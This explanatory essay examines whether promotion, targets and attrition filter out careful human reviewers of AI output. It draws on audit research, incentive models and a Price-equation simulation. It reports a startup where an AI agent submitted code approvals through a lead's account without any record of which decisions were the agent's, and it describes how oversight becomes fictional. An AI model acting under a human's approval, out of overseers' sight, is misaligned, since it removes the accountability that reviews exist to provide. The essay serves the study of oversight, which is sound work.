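# Do organizations filter out the people who carefully check AI output?

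## Who checks AI output and what careful checking is

Organizations that use AI systems to write code, judge insurance requests or analyse data often require a person, called a checker or reviewer, to approve the output before anyone relies on it. This is a form of human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under this definition, people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. An approval protects people only if the checker could have found an error and would have objected to it.

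Suppose a bank's programmers use an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software by itself once someone gives it a task. The agent submits a change to how the bank rounds interest payments, which needs two approvals. The first reviewer spends fifty minutes reading the lines that do the rounding, running the new code on last month's accounts, and testing a negative balance and an account opened on 29 February. She finds nothing wrong and approves. Her colleague reads the agent's summary, sees that the automated tests passed, and approves in one minute. Because the change is correct, nothing that happens later will show who checked it carefully, even though the first reviewer would probably have caught an error that her colleague would have missed.

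The record does not show the difference either. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) points out that an approval on GitHub, where many companies keep their code, consists of an account, a revision (the exact version of the change), a state and a time. Manji is technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, where the record did not even show whether a person had made the decision. Of 263 changes that entered the main version of the product in two weeks of October 2026, 71 had only an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision for some of those approvals and left others to the agent, and nobody noted which were which.

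Do promotion, output targets and resignations gradually remove people who check like the fifty-minute reviewer and keep people who check like her colleague? If so, how much is required human approval still worth, and what would keep the careful people in place?

### Where people check AI output, and why

Software development has the most settled routine for checking. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for review before anyone merges it into the product. The reviewer sees a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and an administrator can block merging until someone has approved. Automated tests usually run as well, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and they can pass by luck. An engineer at Bashi AI ran one agent-built test five times and saw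 it fail three times, although the automated run had passed.

Companies have commercial reasons for wanting a second person's approval. Bashi AI's prospective clients asked how it protected their confidential documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's internal controls. SOC 2 calls for a company to authorize, test and approve changes in a controlled way. Bashi AI chose to offer a non-author's approval as its evidence, though SOC 2 does not prescribe a second reader. The auditor would see the same approval whether the review took one minute or fifty. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the rules of open-source projects, whose code anyone may propose to change, generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and someone who is accountable.

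California's Senate Bill 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), specifies who must check AI output in health insurance. It forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances of the case. A written denial sent to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

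The US federal government has a similar rule for WISeR, a trial that began in six states in January 2026. In the trial, technology companies screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Approvals need no such review, and CMS wants them to be automatic where possible, so the rule guards against wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. The companies earn a percentage of the savings their reviews produce, so a clinician who overturns the software's refusal costs the employer money on that case, unless an appeal would have reversed the refusal anyway. However, CMS audits the decisions and penalizes wrongful refusals, which gives the companies a reason to prevent them.

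Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to address risks that remain despite technical safeguards, as Gaube and colleagues note. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for many uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

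AI developers also pay people to rate or compare a model's answers, then train on the ratings. Raters do not release the answers they grade, but a careless rating still does damage because the next model learns from it. A scientist who puts an AI-made analysis into a paper is responsible for it as the author, and often nobody else checks the analysis before submission.

Often the person who set the agent its task also reviews the result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) shows that this person is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is approving their own work if the agent is considered a tool. Here, a checker is anyone whose approval the organization requires before it uses the output, whether or not they also wrote the instructions. This definition doesn't require independence, and a checker who wants the change merged has a reason to check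 less carefully.

### What makes a checker careful

A careful checker verifies an output, which means gathering enough evidence to find out whether it is wrong, and objects if it is. The evidence must be something that would come out differently if the output were wrong, and much of what passes for review doesn't provide that. Rereading the agent's own summary doesn't, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will usually summarize its misunderstanding fluently. Both engineers whom Manji surveyed made roughly this distinction. One said that review mattered when it "tested the reviewed changes against something outside the diff", such as boundary values, and added little when it amounted to reading the diff alone.

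So careful checking need not be exhaustive. The other engineer, who caught the test that passed by luck, reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". The engineer left the line-by-line reading to other AI agents and then tested their findings against real data. Manji points out that a person who validates an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

The other half of the definition is objecting, which can fail even when the verification succeeds. The same engineer found a wrong figure that would have passed as valid, and approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", that the figure be fixed. GitHub has no category for conditional approval, so it recorded the objection as two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

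Rubber-stamping is approving an output without examining it enough to find an error. It need not reflect a flaw in the reviewer. The fifty-minute reviewer would also rubber-stamp in a job that allowed two minutes per item. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to exercise independent judgment in practice.

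Two numbers describe how well a checker separates bad output from good. The catch rate is the share of errors in the reviewed work that the checker finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker objects to. A throughput metric instead measures how many items a person completes in a given time. By that measure, the one-minute reviewer is fifty times as productive as his colleague.

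Carefulness is easy to confuse with skill, slowness and a tendency to reject. In a made-up example, four people each review the same hundred changes, ten of which contain an error.

| Reviewer | Flawed changes stopped (of 10) | Sound changes stopped (of 90) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | All objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and skilled | 8 | 4 | 80% | 4% | 12 |
| Careful, new to the code | 5 | 9 | 50% | 10% | 14 |
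| Strict and careless | 4 | 36 | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| Approves without checking | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The strict reviewer stops nearly as many flawed changes as the careful newcomer, but only by objecting to two changes in five whatever is in them. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, has a standard way to pull the two apart. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell signal from noise, here flawed output from sound. The criterion, c, is how much evidence a person wants before objecting. With H for the catch rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve,

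d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The skilled reviewer's d′ is about 2.5 and the newcomer's is about 1.3. The strict reviewer's d′ is exactly zero, so they cannot tell good output from bad, and their c is the lowest of the three, so they are the readiest to object. Strictness affects c. Carefulness and skill both affect d′, and the formula cannot separate their effects. A newcomer can run every test and not recognize what the results mean, while an expert may spot the error at a glance.

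The table doesn't include time, and any of the four could be the slowest. A reviewer may take an hour because the evidence takes that long to gather, or because the item sat open during lunch. Conversely, Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that "Speed is not negligence", since familiarity with the work may reflect real expertise.

A defence of careful checking should acknowledge that false alarms waste investigators' time. Jarmak calculates how much for automated monitors that pass suspicious actions on to people. A false-alarm rate of 1% leads to one wasted investigation per hundred harmless actions, and ten thousand per million. The same arithmetic applies to human objections, so a manager is right to want the strict reviewer in the table taken off the job.

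### How to measure carefulness

Counting the errors that each checker catches and misses is an unreliable way to measure careful checking when errors are rare. If one change in a hundred is flawed, a reviewer who handles three hundred will see about three flawed ones. Someone who catches only half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The organization also learns about a missed error only if it causes visible trouble later, so it seldom knows how many errors there were to catch.

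Seeded errors avoid both problems. Someone plants enough known errors in the work to give a meaningful count, records how many each checker finds, and removes the rest before they do harm. Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate of seeded errors among the indicators of whether human review is real. The method measures performance only on the planted errors, which may be easier or odder than those an AI system makes. Checkers who learn to recognize planted errors can also do well on them and badly on all others.

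Blind re-review does not require planted errors. A second qualified person examines a sample of items that a checker has already passed, without knowing the verdict, and the organization compares the two judgments. Jarmak recommends a similar method for automated monitors, in which people review a sample of unflagged cases to estimate what the monitor missed. The sample has to include the kinds of cases where misses are likely, and the estimate then has to be reweighted to match the ordinary mix of work. Re-review requires a second review each time, and it cannot reveal an error that both people would overlook.

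Neither method separates carefulness from skill on its own. One could tell a checker that an item they approved contains an error, and see whether they find it. If they find it quickly, they probably missed it earlier because they weren't looking. If they still can't find it after an honest search, they lacked the skill or the evidence. The warning changes the task, so this test gives only a rough indication.

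Most organizations have numbers that are easier to collect, but they are poor substitutes. One is the override rate, the share of outputs that a checker rejects or alters. In the table, the strict and careless reviewer has by far the highest rate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes that people do override accurate output, because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. A low rate is no easier to interpret, since a careful checker has little to reject when the output is good. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise note that when most outputs in a workplace go through unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be a formality.

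Time spent is a weaker measure of careful checking than it seems, because systems usually log elapsed time instead of time spent checking. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The median time from the opening of a request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments and approved more requests. Yu and colleagues think the requests spent most of the extra hours in a queue.

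The number of comments on a change does not show how carefully it was checked, since a maintainer may inspect it closely and write nothing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives this caution about its own counts. The length of a review does not show care either. On 14 October one of Bashi AI's engineers approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of between 459 and 870 characters. One of the two engineers told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews and that a person then checks the findings. Manji had both the platform's records and the saved logs of the lead's own agents, but could not tell whether all eight pull requests had been checked carefully or none had.

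## The claim premise by premise, with a numerical model

Suppose a company did measure its checkers properly, with seeded errors, every year for a decade. Would the share of careful checkers fall? The argument that it would goes like this:

1. Some checkers are lastingly more careful than others.
2. Careful checking lowers a person's visible output.
3. The organization gives little credit for what careful checking achieves.
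4. The organization keeps people, promotes them and assigns them work according to their visible output.

Therefore careful checkers make up a shrinking share of the people who check.

No known study has followed individual reviewers of AI output to see who gets promoted and who leaves, so nobody has directly tested the whole argument. Each premise can still be tested separately, and each faces a serious objection.

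### The four premises

Carefulness may depend more on the job than on the person. Jarmak objects to telling reviewers to be more careful, because that treats attention as a personality trait. Jarmak argues that when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. If so, replacing one reviewer with another changes little, and the filtering argument fails at its first step. But everyone can become less careful under pressure while the same few people remain the most careful, and filtering requires only that this ranking last. A company could test whether it does by planting errors in the work the same people review, twice, some months apart and under different workloads. Reviewers who change teams, like vehicle inspectors who change garages, would provide a harder test. If they soon check as carefully as their new colleagues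 do, their carefulness depended on the team.

Careful checking may not reduce output if output includes the work that errors cause later, even though one reviewer at the bank took fifty minutes and the other took one. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafted briefs for wrong figures. Those who wrongly believed that the drafter rarely erred saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but they let a wrong figure reach the client in 22.5% of briefs. At 600 minutes of damage per wrong figure, that averaged 135 minutes of damage per draft. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a wrong figure caused less than about 95 minutes of damage. The reviewers seem to have been AI models, and the experimenters chose the 600-minute figure, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it in a workplace.

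The premise therefore depends on the word "visible". If another team repairs the damage, or the repair happens the next year, the quick reviewer's record shows only the 21 minutes saved. A company could test this by charging repair time to whoever approved the faulty item and then comparing a year's output from careful and quick reviewers. If the careful ones produce as much or more, the premise holds only because the company's usual figures leave out the repairs.

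Some companies make workers pay for careless work, which counts against the premise about credit. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the US. In 1994 and 1995, the company switched from hourly pay to paying installers for each window they fitted. Quality could easily have suffered, but a badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to refit it unpaid and pay for the new glass before getting another paid job.

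An approved error in software is rarely so easy to trace. The bank's rounding error might surface only when someone opened an account on 29 February, after an AI agent, a set of automated tests and two human reviewers had all passed it. To test the premise in a given company, one could list the errors that surfaced after approval and count how often the company identified the approver and changed that person's appraisal or pay. One could also count how often catching an error before approval improved the checker's appraisal or pay.

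Evidence from outside AI suggests that organizations reward what they can count. Benson, Li and Shue found in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019) that firms promoted salespeople for their sales at the expense of other observable traits that better predicted success as a manager. According to NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), the working paper covered 214 firms, and promoting outstanding sellers was associated with falling sales among their new subordinates. Retention can also follow output. At a car-glass company that Shaw and Lazear studied, the workers who stayed longer produced more.

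However, careful checkers are presumably often conscientious, and conscientious people tend to do well at work. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* cites research in which conscientiousness predicts job performance more consistently than the other main personality traits do, and in which conscientious employees are less likely to quit. Attrition could therefore even favour careful checkers. This evidence may call for some caution, since *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) estimates that the trait's validity is overstated by around 30%. Conscientiousness also combines deliberation, which would slow a checker down, with a drive to achieve, which could speed a checker up in a company that counts approvals. Tracking the careers of checkers with known catch rates would settle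 the question. If the premise is right, then of two people who catch the same share of errors, the one with more approvals will be more likely to stay, be promoted or get more of the work.

Promotion can also work against the argument. If a company makes its fastest reviewers managers and they stop reviewing, careful people become a larger share of the reviewers who remain. Promotion supports the argument only if the promoted people keep approving work, or if they hire and evaluate the people who approve it.

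### How selection can work without intent

The argument doesn't require anyone to want careless checking. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) made this point about scientists in *The natural selection of bad science*. Selection requires that practices vary, that the variation affects who succeeds, and that newcomers adopt the practices of those who succeed. Habits that lead to publications help a scientist get a post and train students, who pick up the same habits, and this can happen even if everyone involved is honest and doing their best.

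Smaldino and McElreath tested this logic in a simulation of 100 laboratories. A lab that puts in more effort reports fewer false positives but works more slowly. At the starting effort of 75, a lab begins a new study in 62.5% of time steps, and 5% of its tests of false hypotheses come out positive. At an effort of 15, the figures are 76.5% and 20%. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. After each step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the highest accumulated rewards starts a new lab, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes. Although no lab cheats or adjusts its methods to get ahead, effort fell over a million steps, and the share of published findings that were false rose.

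Punishing errors did not prevent the decline. In further runs, labs repeated one another's studies, and a lab whose result failed to hold up lost 100 times what a publication was worth. Even when half of all studies were repeats, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. A simpler version of the model showed why. With enough repeats, careful labs could do better on average, but some careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the best records of all. The same could happen to reviewers. Suppose a company disciplines a third of its quick reviewers each year for errors they let through. The other two-thirds have clean records and more approvals than their careful colleagues, so a company that promotes the reviewers with the best records will promote them.

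In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and reproduced all but one of the results. An error in the original code had meant that changes in a lab's tendency to repeat studies had no effect. In the corrected version, labs switched almost entirely to low-effort repeats for a while, then returned to low-effort new research, so the original conclusion still held.

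A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not that it describes a real institution. Smaldino and McElreath also examined real studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, and found that they had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This figure did not improve despite decades of advice. Selection would explain that, but so would scientists knowingly choosing low-effort studies because they are rewarded for them, and Smaldino and McElreath think both probably happen. They also acknowledge that careers rarely depend on publication counts alone. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) that changes to publishing and funding can impede the decline in research quality.

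### Separating selection from adaptation

Selection changes who is in a group, while adaptation changes how the same people behave. The Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price derived for genetics, separates the two. In words, the change in a group's average equals the part due to some members gaining or losing their share of the group, plus the part due to changes within the members who remain. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form that amounts to

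Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here, z is a reviewer's catch rate this year, z̄ is the group's average, and Δz is the change in that reviewer's catch rate by next year. The weight w is the reviewer's share of the group next year divided by their share this year, so someone who leaves has a w of zero. If 80 of 100 reviewers stay and nobody joins, each of the 80 has a w of 1.25, because their share rises from 1/100 to 1/80. E is the average over this year's group. Cov is the covariance, which is the selection term, and it is negative when people with high catch rates tend to have low w. The other term measures adaptation and any other change within people, such as lost skill.

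The equation follows from these definitions. Next year's average is E[w(z + Δz)]. Subtracting this year's average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because w averages one, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance. Gardner therefore stresses that the equation, which divides up a change that has already happened, is an identity and predicts nothing.

One can also count shares of reviews instead of shares of staff. A reviewer whose share of the items doubles next year then has a w of two, and one promoted out of reviewing has a w of zero. The selection term therefore covers resignation, promotion and the assignment of work.

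An average alone cannot show which term is responsible. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity looked almost identical, although selection caused the decline in the first version, played no part in the second and worked against it in the third.

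A falling average catch rate doesn't prove that careful checkers are leaving, either. Suppose a company hires nobody, and its average falls from 50% to 45%. If the people who stayed had averaged 52% the year before, the people who left had below-average catch rates, and their departure raised the company's average by two points. The average still fell because the catch rate of the people who stayed dropped by seven points.

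Lazear had the records to separate the two at Safelite. Output per installer was 36% higher under the new pay, but only 20% higher when he compared workers with their own earlier output. He attributed the rest to workers leaving and joining, though some of it could reflect which workers the company moved to the new pay first. The published version, Lazear (2000), puts the total gain at 44%. Sick leave is an even clearer case of selection. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60%, yet individual workers took about as many as before. The people most likely to take sick leave had left, and the company had hired people who took less. So a change in what a company pays for can alter its workforce considerably within a year and a half, at least where output is as easy to count as installed windscreens.

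### A model of 100 reviewers

The four premises leave out hiring, and so does the basic Price equation. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* notes that arrivals from outside need an additional term. If h is the share of next year's staff who are new, and z̄ᵣ is the recruits' average catch rate, then

Δz̄ = (1 − h)[Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] + h(z̄ᵣ − z̄).

A model with invented numbers shows how much the recruits matter. A company has 100 reviewers, 50 careful and 50 quick, and none of them ever switches from one group to the other. Each year 75% of the careful reviewers and 85% of the quick ones stay, and the company replaces everyone who leaves.

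In an average first year, 37.5 careful and 42.5 quick reviewers stay. If half of the 20 recruits are careful, the company ends the year with 47.5 careful reviewers, down from 50. The equation gives the same result. If z is one for a careful reviewer and zero for a quick one, the covariance is −0.03125. The adaptation term is zero, and the recruits' term is also zero in the first year because the recruits are as careful as the staff they join. Multiplying the covariance by the 80% of staff who are not new gives −0.025, a fall of 2.5 careful reviewers per 100 staff.

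The decline slows and then stops. If C is this year's number of careful reviewers, next year's is

0.75C + ½[0.25C + 0.15(100 − C)] = 0.8C + 7.5,

which settles at 37.5. At that point about 9.4 careful and 9.4 quick reviewers leave each year, and the recruits replace both exactly.

The recruits might instead resemble the staff who remain, for example because reviewers recommend people like themselves. Attraction-selection-attrition theory, from organizational psychology, holds that organizations tend to become more uniform in this way. With such recruits, the ratio of careful to quick reviewers shrinks by the same factor each year, 0.75/0.85, and keeps falling toward zero. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation resembles this case because its new labs copy the methods of existing ones.

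| Careful reviewers out of 100 | Half of recruits careful | Recruits resemble remaining staff | 62.5% of recruits careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After 1 year | 47.5 | 46.9 | 50 |
| After 5 years | 41.6 | 34.8 | 50 |
| After 10 years | 38.8 | 22.2 | 50 |
| After 20 years | 37.6 | 7.6 | 50 |
| Eventually | 37.5 | 0 | 50 |

Hiring therefore matters as much as attrition. A company can keep half its staff careful either by raising the careful share of its recruits from 50% to 62.5% or by making careful and quick people equally likely to stay. If the mix of recruits is fixed, the ratio of careful to quick staff settles at the ratio among recruits multiplied by the quick reviewers' leaving rate and divided by the careful reviewers' leaving rate. With recruits split evenly, that is 1 × 15/25, or 0.6. Lowering both leaving rates in the same proportion doesn't change the final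 mix, but it slows the decline in the careful share. With leaving rates of 5% and 3%, half the decline takes about 17 years instead of three.

Assigning work by speed can do more damage than attrition. Suppose careful reviewers catch 80% of errors and quick ones catch 20%. If everyone handles the same number of items, the catch rate starts at 50% and attrition eventually lowers it to 42.5%. If quick reviewers handle twice as many items each, the catch rate is only 40% before anyone leaves, and attrition then lowers it to about 34%.

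Chance would make these effects hard to see in a real company of this size. There is about a one in eight chance that at least as many quick reviewers as careful ones would leave in the first year, even though careful reviewers are more likely to leave. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* also cautions that chance can inflate the covariance in the Price equation. An observer would need records from several years or many companies to detect the pattern.

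### Other reasons why checking gets weaker

Selection takes years, but people can start checking less carefully within weeks. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who kept reviewing, and found that they approved more requests and wrote fewer comments over time. A manager who sets a target of thirty approvals a day may cause the same change in staff who have no plans to leave. A group's norms can also shift until its members consider a brief look a proper check.

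Loss of skill through disuse is a different problem, because people may try as hard as before and still catch less. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply to AI agents the old finding about automation that operators lose skill and awareness as machines take over the work, and so become least prepared to step in when it matters most. People who learn a job with AI assistance may never acquire the skill. A company's records would show them as recruits with low catch rates, and an observer could mistake a failure of training for the company's preference for quick people.

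Skilled people stop checking when they trust automation too much. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers who were told that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40. Across the whole experiment, every review in which the reviewer looked up a line exposing the wrong figure led to a correction. All 16 missed errors came from reviews in which the reviewer had not looked at such a line, so lack of ability explained none of them. If human reviewers behave similarly, telling them the real error rate could restore their checking without replacing anyone.

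Overload can weaken checking even when people are skilled and suitably suspicious. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If a hundred reviewers each have 30 hours a week, C is 3,000 hours, enough to review 6,000 changes for half an hour each. If AI agents double the number of changes to 12,000, the company must leave half of them unreviewed or give each one fifteen minutes. Hiring and training raise C, but more slowly than AI can raise V. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

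Finally, a company may abolish the checking role, for instance by letting software approve routine changes. Careful and quick checkers then both lose the work. If the company keeps human review only for the hardest cases and gives those to its best people, the remaining checkers may even be more careful on average, while no human checks most of the output.

With records that follow individuals and include regular seeded-error tests, an observer could tell these causes apart.

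| Cause | Catch rates of people who stay | What else the observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Steady | Careful checkers leave or lose work more often than quick ones, or recruits are less careful |
| Adaptation to incentives or norms | Fall | The fall follows a new target or a move to another team, and reverses when the target or team changes back |
| Loss of skill | Fall | People miss errors even with ample time and a warning that an error is there, but improve with practice |
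| Over-trust | Fall for AI output, steady for human work | People open less of the evidence, and recover once they learn the true error rate |
| Overload | Fall in busy weeks | Catch rates recover in quiet weeks |
| Abolition of the role | Steady | Reviews of one kind of work stop on a particular date, whoever used to do them |

Several causes can operate at once, and one can produce another. If overload keeps careful people from doing the job properly, they may be the first to resign. The records would then show both lower catch rates in busy weeks and a negative selection term. Hiring more careful people would help only briefly, because the same workload would drive them out too.

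## Why careful checking earns little credit

The bank's records showed the same approval for the fifty-minute review and the one-minute review. Economists, accounting researchers and psychologists have found reasons why careful checking would earn little credit even in a well-run organization. Most of these reasons get stronger as errors become rarer.

### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure and pay for results on only the first. The worker still puts some effort into the second, out of pride or interest. Both tasks draw on the same time and attention, so working harder at one makes the other more of a burden. If the employer then pays more for the first task, the worker does more of it and less of the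 second.

A made-up example puts numbers on the trade-off. Let a be the weekly hours a reviewer spends clearing items and v the hours spent verifying them, and suppose this effort has a personal cost of

½a² + ½v² + ½av − 30a − 30v.

The last two terms stand for the satisfaction of each kind of work. Without a bonus, the reviewer does best by spending 20 hours on each. If the company pays a bonus of 6 for each hour's worth of cleared items, the reviewer's best choice becomes 28 hours of clearing and 16 of verifying, so the company gains eight hours of clearing and loses four of verification. If an hour of verification is worth twice as much to the company as an hour of clearing, these changes cancel out and the company is worse off by the amount of the bonus.

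Holmström and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the general case:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes tiring by itself, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the random variation in the measure. In the example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. If verification is worth twice as much as clearing, the numerator is zero, so the best bonus is also zero, however precisely the company can count approvals. This is how Holmström and Milgrom explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of part of the job. The car-glass company Safelite avoided the problem because its pay scheme covered quality as well as speed.

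So far this is adaptation, since the same reviewer checks less under the bonus. It can lead to selection if reviewers differ in how much they like verifying. If a second reviewer has 36 instead of 30 in the last term of the formula, they spend 24 hours on each task under the same bonus. They do 50% more verification than the first reviewer and earn a seventh less in bonuses.

An employer who understood all this would presumably stop rewarding speed. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman offer a reason why many don't in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001). In their account, a team's results depend on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning the state of its equipment and methods. Capability decays unless people spend time maintaining it, but when a manager demands more output, people cut maintenance first. Output rises at once and the damage appears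 only later, so the manager concludes that pressure works and that the staff had been holding back. When output falls, the manager therefore applies more pressure. People who prevent breakdowns also get less notice than people who repair them, because they have no event to point to.

Repenning and Sterman drew on case studies of improvement programmes in companies. Reviewing differs from maintenance in that a reviewer who catches an error leaves a comment the manager can read. But the manager can't tell from the comment what harm the error would have done. A one-line correction before release looks trivial compared with the same correction made at two in the morning while the payment system is down.

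### Investigating and finding nothing

Most of a careful checker's work turns up no errors. The same is true of financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are correct. Researchers have tested how supervisors rate these auditors.

*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes a case in which an auditor notices that a client has changed its assumptions about how long several kinds of equipment will last. The client has paperwork to support the change, but the auditor runs extra tests. The figures turn out to be fine, but the tests have annoyed the client and pushed the audit over its time budget. Joseph Brazel and fellow researchers call this "costly skepticism", which NC State University (2021) explains as scepticism that was reasonable and cost something but uncovered no fraud or error.

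In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how much the result of an auditor's extra checking influences supervisors' ratings of that work. The staff member's judgments and actions stayed the same, and only the result of the investigation differed. Supervisors rated the staff member lower when the investigation found no misstatement (a wrong figure in the accounts). Judging a decision to check by what it found is called the outcome effect. Consulting a superior along the way improved the ratings but did not effectively remove the effect. Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that the penalty persisted even when the evaluators had approved the extra work. Practising auditors told Brazel and colleagues that they expected their superiors to behave this way, so the effect can discourage checking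 before anyone has received a bad rating.

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same penalty in three further studies. They also tried to remove it. Extra testing usually causes a budget overrun, so they had the budget file formally attribute the overrun to the auditor's sceptical judgments and actions, to keep supervisors from mistaking it for inefficiency. The penalty did not shrink. Brazel and Tammie Schaefer worked on both papers, so this was not an independent replication.

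In a conference paper, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute what these results mean. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of the extra investigation, its outcome and the budget overrun. Auditors who found a misstatement again received higher ratings than those who didn't. But Marshall and colleagues concluded that supervisors rewarded the successful auditors and did not penalize the others, even for going over budget. If the researchers are right, investigating can raise an auditor's rating but not lower it.

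How much this matters depends on how often an investigation finds something. Suppose one in twenty does. If supervisors penalize the other nineteen, the reward for the successful one has to exceed nineteen times the penalty before investigating improves an auditor's ratings. If supervisors don't penalize anyone, investigating helps only one time in twenty, and the auditor still has to do the work. Misstatements seem to be rare. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 51 audits in which nearly 60% of 160 sampling tests found no misstatement. The audit seniors in its own experiment averaged almost three years' experience, yet 26% had never detected a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter.

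Audit firms rank their staff against one another to decide raises, bonuses and promotions, so even going unrewarded can hurt an auditor. An auditor who gets an average mark for sound work that finds nothing will fall behind an equally careful colleague who happened to find a problem.

*The outcome effect*, a 2013 review of accounting research, considers how far judging people by results is an undesirable bias. When a manager cannot see how someone worked, a caught error is some evidence of care. In the 2016 experiment, however, the evaluators were rating identical conduct, so the result could add little to what they knew about it. According to *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, supervisors discouraged costly scepticism even when they acknowledged that it was appropriate.

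Supervisors may be able to correct for the outcome effect. Brown and Millar (2023), in *A matter of perspective*, prompted some supervising auditors to take the staff auditor's point of view before writing a review. According to Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes*, the prompt encouraged them to think about the challenges the person had faced and write down a few thoughts. These supervisors gave higher ratings than others did to a staff auditor who was justifiably sceptical but found nothing. A firm that adopted the prompt would want to check that it didn't also raise the ratings of auditors who had skipped the work. Firms could also reward costly scepticism directly, though this can backfire.

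These experiments measured ratings in hypothetical cases, but *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) found a similar bias in a real workplace, professional football. Whether a team narrowly wins or narrowly loses is almost no evidence of how well a player played. Yet coaches rated players sharply lower after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger where coaches relied on objective measures that captured less of the performance. Approval counts leave out most of what a reviewer does, so supervisors who rely on them would probably show the same bias.

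Managers of people who check AI output may be more lenient than audit supervisors. An auditor who follows a false lead annoys a paying client, whereas questioning an AI agent's work won't annoy the agent. It may still greatly annoy a colleague who is waiting to release that work.

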